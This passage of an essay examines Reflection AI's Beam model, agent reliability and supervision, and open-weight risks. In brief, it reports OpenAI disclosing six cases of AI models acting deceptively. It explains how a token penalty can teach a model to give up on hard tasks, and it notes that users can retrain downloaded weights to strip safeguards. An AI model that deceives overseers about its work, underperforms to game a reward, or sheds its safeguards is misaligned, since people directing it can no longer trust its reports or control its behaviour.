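Beam also scored 81.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 66.1 on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro. These results are respectable for a company's first model, but not close to what a superintelligent coder would score. Reflection calls Beam competitive with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but the newer GLM 5.3 is well ahead of both. FutureSearch put Beam tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, a general measure of ability. One of Beam's weakest results was on a test of answering questions about how a codebase works, which was Asimov's purpose. Beam scored 31.8 per cent, against 68.0 for Kimi K3.

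In the table, models that are better at software engineering are mostly better at business workflows too. This fits Reflection's claim about skills, but it would also be expected if developers with better data and more computing power improve everything at once. Beam and GLM 5.2 have almost the same scores on the two coding tests, yet Beam leads by 13 points on AutomationBench. Something besides coding ability must explain a gap that size, possibly Beam's separate training on professional work.

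### What remains of coding first

Reflection has abandoned the order of its plan. It had no superintelligent coding system when it began training Beam on web search and office documents. Beam's RL run still partly followed the old order, with mathematics and code coming before search.

The claim that abilities transfer seamlessly has held up less well than the claim about order. The team wrote in the technical report that agents "need to do more than write code". To cover the rest, they gathered professional documents from many occupations, wrote criteria for judging the work and built new defences against cheating. Much of this effort would have been unnecessary if coding ability had carried over as smoothly as the 2025 post suggested.

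The idea of a blueprint has held up much better. The team made their synthetic office tasks with the three-stage recipe they had used for command-line tasks, but replaced the tests with a judge. A coding agent built the synthetic command-line tasks, and an agent in a similar sandbox assembled each office task, including the manager's instructions, the model answer and the marking criteria. Other models then rejected more than half of these office tasks as defective. Using agents to build tasks is also a modest example of agents speeding up AI research, the route to superintelligence that the 2025 post never argued for.

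Reflection AI still says it is building superintelligence, and still expects RL at scale to produce the next advances. The change therefore does little to weaken Antonoglou's own argument, because he had always put more weight on RL than on code. It weakens the company's original claim more, because success with a general model trained directly on many kinds of work would not show that coding was the gateway.

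## How long can agents work alone, and what is left for people?

People can leave an agent to work alone only if it is reliable. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that LLM agents were not yet reliable, but he expected that within a few years models would become "powerful and reliable agents" that carry out tasks independently.

### How small errors add up

AlphaGo Master set a high standard by winning 60 online games in a row. A program with a 95 per cent chance of winning each game would do that only about 5 per cent of the time, so Master's chance of winning each game against those opponents was probably higher than 95 per cent.

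The longer a task is, the more reliable an agent must be at each step. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any error ruins the result, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent, chance of finishing correctly. At 95 per cent per step, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent. The agent becomes far more useful without getting any more steps right first time. This supports Antonoglou's view that the best way to make models reliable is to have them learn from their mistakes, as people do. But on a task of 1,000 steps, the same agent's chance of success falls back to 37 per cent.

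Real errors are not independent. Many do no harm, and an agent can often retry a failed step, but some errors spoil everything that follows. An agent that misreads the request at the start may do the rest competently and still produce the wrong thing. It may also miss the problem when it checks its work, because it checks against the same misreading. Similarly, the untrained Kimi model in Mehta and colleagues' experiment tested only the cases its code already handled.

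The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs agents on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This is useful for tracking progress, but a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work. If an agent has an even chance of finishing an eight-hour task and is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, it has a 90 per cent chance only on tasks of up to about 73 minutes, and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. Tasks that suit automatic scoring also tend to be tidier than ordinary work, where nobody has written down everything the agent needs to know.

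### Planning and memory

Antonoglou also wanted agents to plan better. MuZero is a closer precedent for an agent in an office than AlphaZero, because it had to learn its own simulator. It learned to predict what would follow from an action by training on trajectories, the full sequences of steps from its own attempts. Antonoglou said it modelled only what its search needed, namely the future reward, the value of future positions and the moves it would choose there. He said this made sense partly because networks at the time were too small to model everything.

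A coding agent could plan in a similar way by predicting whether a change will break a program, without predicting every line of the program's output. Its predictions may still be wrong in a system it has never seen. Antonoglou also proposes learning in context for such cases, meaning that the agent picks up a new task or tool as it works, without any change to the model's parameters. On a long job, the agent also has to remember what it has learned, so that it still follows a rule in the sixth hour that it learned in the first.

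In some of the longest tests of agents working alone, the agents run shops. Andon Labs builds businesses run by AI agents, and says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it does so to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a trial with Andon Labs, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic described the result as close to success, with some curious failures.

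The shop did better in the second phase, when Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic had also rewritten the instructions and added new tools, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better models. Any part that did would look like the general improvement Reflection hopes for, because nobody had trained these models specifically to run a shop.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later store manager, Luna, dismissed an employee in San Francisco who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it, and had to be reminded of it before acting. The step-by-step arithmetic leaves out this kind of failure, in which each decision may have looked reasonable on the day but the agent was not following its own policy.

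Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that vending machines are much easier for agents to run than a café or a shop, which involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. A vending agent called Vendo also did well when about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick it. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff and presented a request as officially approved, and Vendo rejected it. That is encouraging, although the test was short and the journalists had no money at stake.

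### Learning from long attempts

Agents can learn to plan and recover from mistakes only if their training identifies which steps helped. Antonoglou raised this issue, known as the credit assignment problem, with Turing Post. If one serious mistake at step 40 of 100 makes an attempt fail, the simplest training method makes all 100 steps less likely, including the 99 that were sound.

AlphaGo's value network suggests a better method. The developers had the program play a huge number of games against itself, then trained the network to predict the winner from any position. If the estimated chance of winning drops from 70 to 40 per cent after one move, that move was probably a serious mistake, whatever happened later. An agent on a software project would need a similar estimate of whether a half-finished program will work. This is much harder to learn because projects differ, whereas every game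 of Go has the same board and rules. A poor design can also look fine until somebody tries to build on it.

Reflection has relied heavily on scale. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computers in which a model practises. That total includes sandboxes used for evaluations and experiments. The company's fleet peaked at 883,006 virtual processors.

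Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and customers pay for each one, so Reflection lowered Beam's reward when it used more than it needed. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task".

For example, suppose success earns 1 point and the token penalty for a full attempt is 0.1. An agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time loses 0.05 points per attempt on average, so it does better by giving up at once. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time gains 0.2 points on average, so it does better by trying. The penalty therefore discourages effort most on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

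Antonoglou's solution was to use a very large amount of RL, which he said eventually teaches a model to succeed while staying brief. Asked what Beam had lost in exchange, he replied, "You don't give up anything." To test that, Reflection would need to compare Beam with a copy trained the same way but without the penalty.

### Passengers, directors and users

Reflection's founders and investors have described the human role in several ways. Summify reports that Laskin compared the coding assistants of early 2025 to cruise control, because the engineer still did most of the driving. Reflection wanted to build the self-driving car, an agent that takes a task from start to finish with minimal supervision. AIM Research's *Google DeepMind Veterans Raise $130M to Build AI That Codes Without Humans* uses the same comparison, but with "without human intervention" in place of minimal supervision. The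 difference matters a great deal to the engineer, because having to watch an agent throughout saves little time.

In its launch statement, Sequoia Capital imagined developers as "directors of autonomous coding agents". Engineering teams would design the first agents for specific, well-scoped tasks, and in the long run everybody would direct agents that do knowledge work. Small tasks reduce the number of steps an agent has to repeat. The agent in the earlier arithmetic, which gets 99 per cent of steps right and never repairs its errors, needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or about 273 steps, to complete a 100-step job in one piece. If a director divides the job into ten equal parts, checks each one and sends back any that is wrong, the agent needs only about 111 steps in total, but the director has to do about 11 reviews instead of 2.7.

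That assumes the director catches every error, which is optimistic. On the same assumption, an agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can do the whole task in one piece with about 1.1 reviews on average. As agents improve, directors would have less reason to break work up and could supervise more agents, until choosing tasks took up most of their time. Sequoia expected agents to do some of the choosing too. The same statement describes them working continuously and "spotting and solving problems proactively".

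According to AIM Research, Raviraj Jain, a partner at Lightspeed, said that Reflection wanted to free developers for more complex challenges, not replace them. That aim fits the chores that the first agents were meant to do, but it is hard to reconcile with Reflection's definition of superintelligence. A system that does most cognitive work on a computer would presumably take on the complex challenges too.

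In Luna's shop, the agent was the manager and a person worked the shifts, the reverse of Sequoia's picture. Nobody at Reflection has proposed this, but an agent that can plan and delegate could direct people as well as other agents, particularly where the work is physical.

Antonoglou has said less about jobs than his colleagues and investors have. If AGI is a productivity tool, as he describes it, its users still decide what to do and judge the result. When Se asked what Reflection optimises for, he answered that adoption was "the only metric that truly matters", though the company also runs private evaluations that resemble real uses. Reflection AI's team had already said in a 2025 post that user feedback would help make its systems reliable and responsibly designed.

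Adoption is a reasonable test of whether a product is useful, and it is harder to game than a public benchmark, but it is a much weaker test of safety. People keep using tools that save them time despite occasional failures, and those failures may harm somebody else. Users also tend to notice crashes sooner than security holes.

### Checking work better than one's own

The AlphaGo team had expert players test the program and report its mistakes. Antonoglou explained that such systems have blind spots that their developers' own measurements can miss, and that the only way to find them is to have "the best humans playing against them". Lee exposed one of AlphaGo's blind spots with move 78.

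Expert testing works less well once the system is better than the experts. AlphaGo's developers at first misjudged move 37, but this mattered little because the Go game continued and AlphaGo won. A director who receives an equally strange plan for a company's software may have no comparable result to judge it by. Rejecting the plan could discard the kind of discovery that Reflection wants superintelligence to make, but approving it on trust would leave the work without real supervision.

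Antonoglou does not say in either of his long interviews how people would supervise work that is better than their own. He comes closest when he mentions expert testers, user feedback and outside researchers, but all three depend on people recognising faults.

People can sometimes check work they could not do themselves. Anybody can time a program to see whether it runs faster, and a computer can check a formal proof that few mathematicians could have written. People can also require approval before an agent spends money or deletes data, which limits the damage even if they cannot judge the quality of its work. To check a business strategy or the design of a large system, they would probably need help from other AI models. Reflection already uses models as judges in training, but somebody then has to establish that the judges are right.

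Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes a September 2026 announcement in which OpenAI disclosed the six incidents. OpenAI also said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Deception makes supervision harder at any level of skill, because someone directing an agent who relies on its own report of its work needs that report to be honest.

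### Open weights

Antonoglou's main answer on safety is openness. He told Turing Post that when a lab shares its models, researchers around the world can test them, find their blind spots and work out how to make them safer. He compared this to open-source software, which he said tends to be safer because more people examine the code.

Se raised OpenClaw, an open agent that people run on their own computers and that had surprised its users with its behavior. Antonoglou thought it "was a good thing". He said many people inside the big labs already knew that capable agents need careful handling, but outsiders did not because the labs were not sharing what they knew. In his view, OpenClaw made the danger obvious, and researchers began to work on it. He is probably right that a public failure drew more attention than a private one would have. But by his own account, the labs could also have warned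 people by publishing what they knew, which would not have put anyone's computer at risk.

A lab that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies that people have downloaded, and skilled users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. Marshall reports that Beam has an Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is irrevocable, so the release is also legally permanent.

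The comparison with open-source software is weakest here. When somebody finds a security hole in a program, its maintainers can usually fix it and publish the correction. A blind spot in a neural network may be harder to fix cleanly, and people who want to exploit it can keep the old version. Outside scrutiny can still make the next model safer and warn users of the current one, but it cannot do much about people who want the model to misbehave.

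The developer therefore has to exercise most of its control before release. A Reflection job advertisement on Teal describes a safety role for someone who would attack the company's models to find their weaknesses, confirm that every release meets its risk thresholds, and act as "a critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases". This person has to predict what people will do with a model after modifying it, which is harder than testing the unmodified model.

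Antonoglou thinks keeping models closed has a serious danger of its own. When Se asked what concerned him as a builder of powerful systems, he named the concentration of power in the closed labs and the growing gap between them and other researchers. He said he felt "almost a moral obligation" to build open models. According to Summify, Laskin similarly worried at the launch that a few companies would keep the most capable coding models for themselves and give the public weakened ones.

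Both dangers grow as models improve, because a stronger model gives more power to whoever controls it and can do more harm in the hands of anyone who downloads it. Beam's release probably added little to the second danger, since several stronger open-weight models were already available. Reflection could not make the same defence if it became the lab that builds the best models in the world, which is the ambition Antonoglou described to Se.
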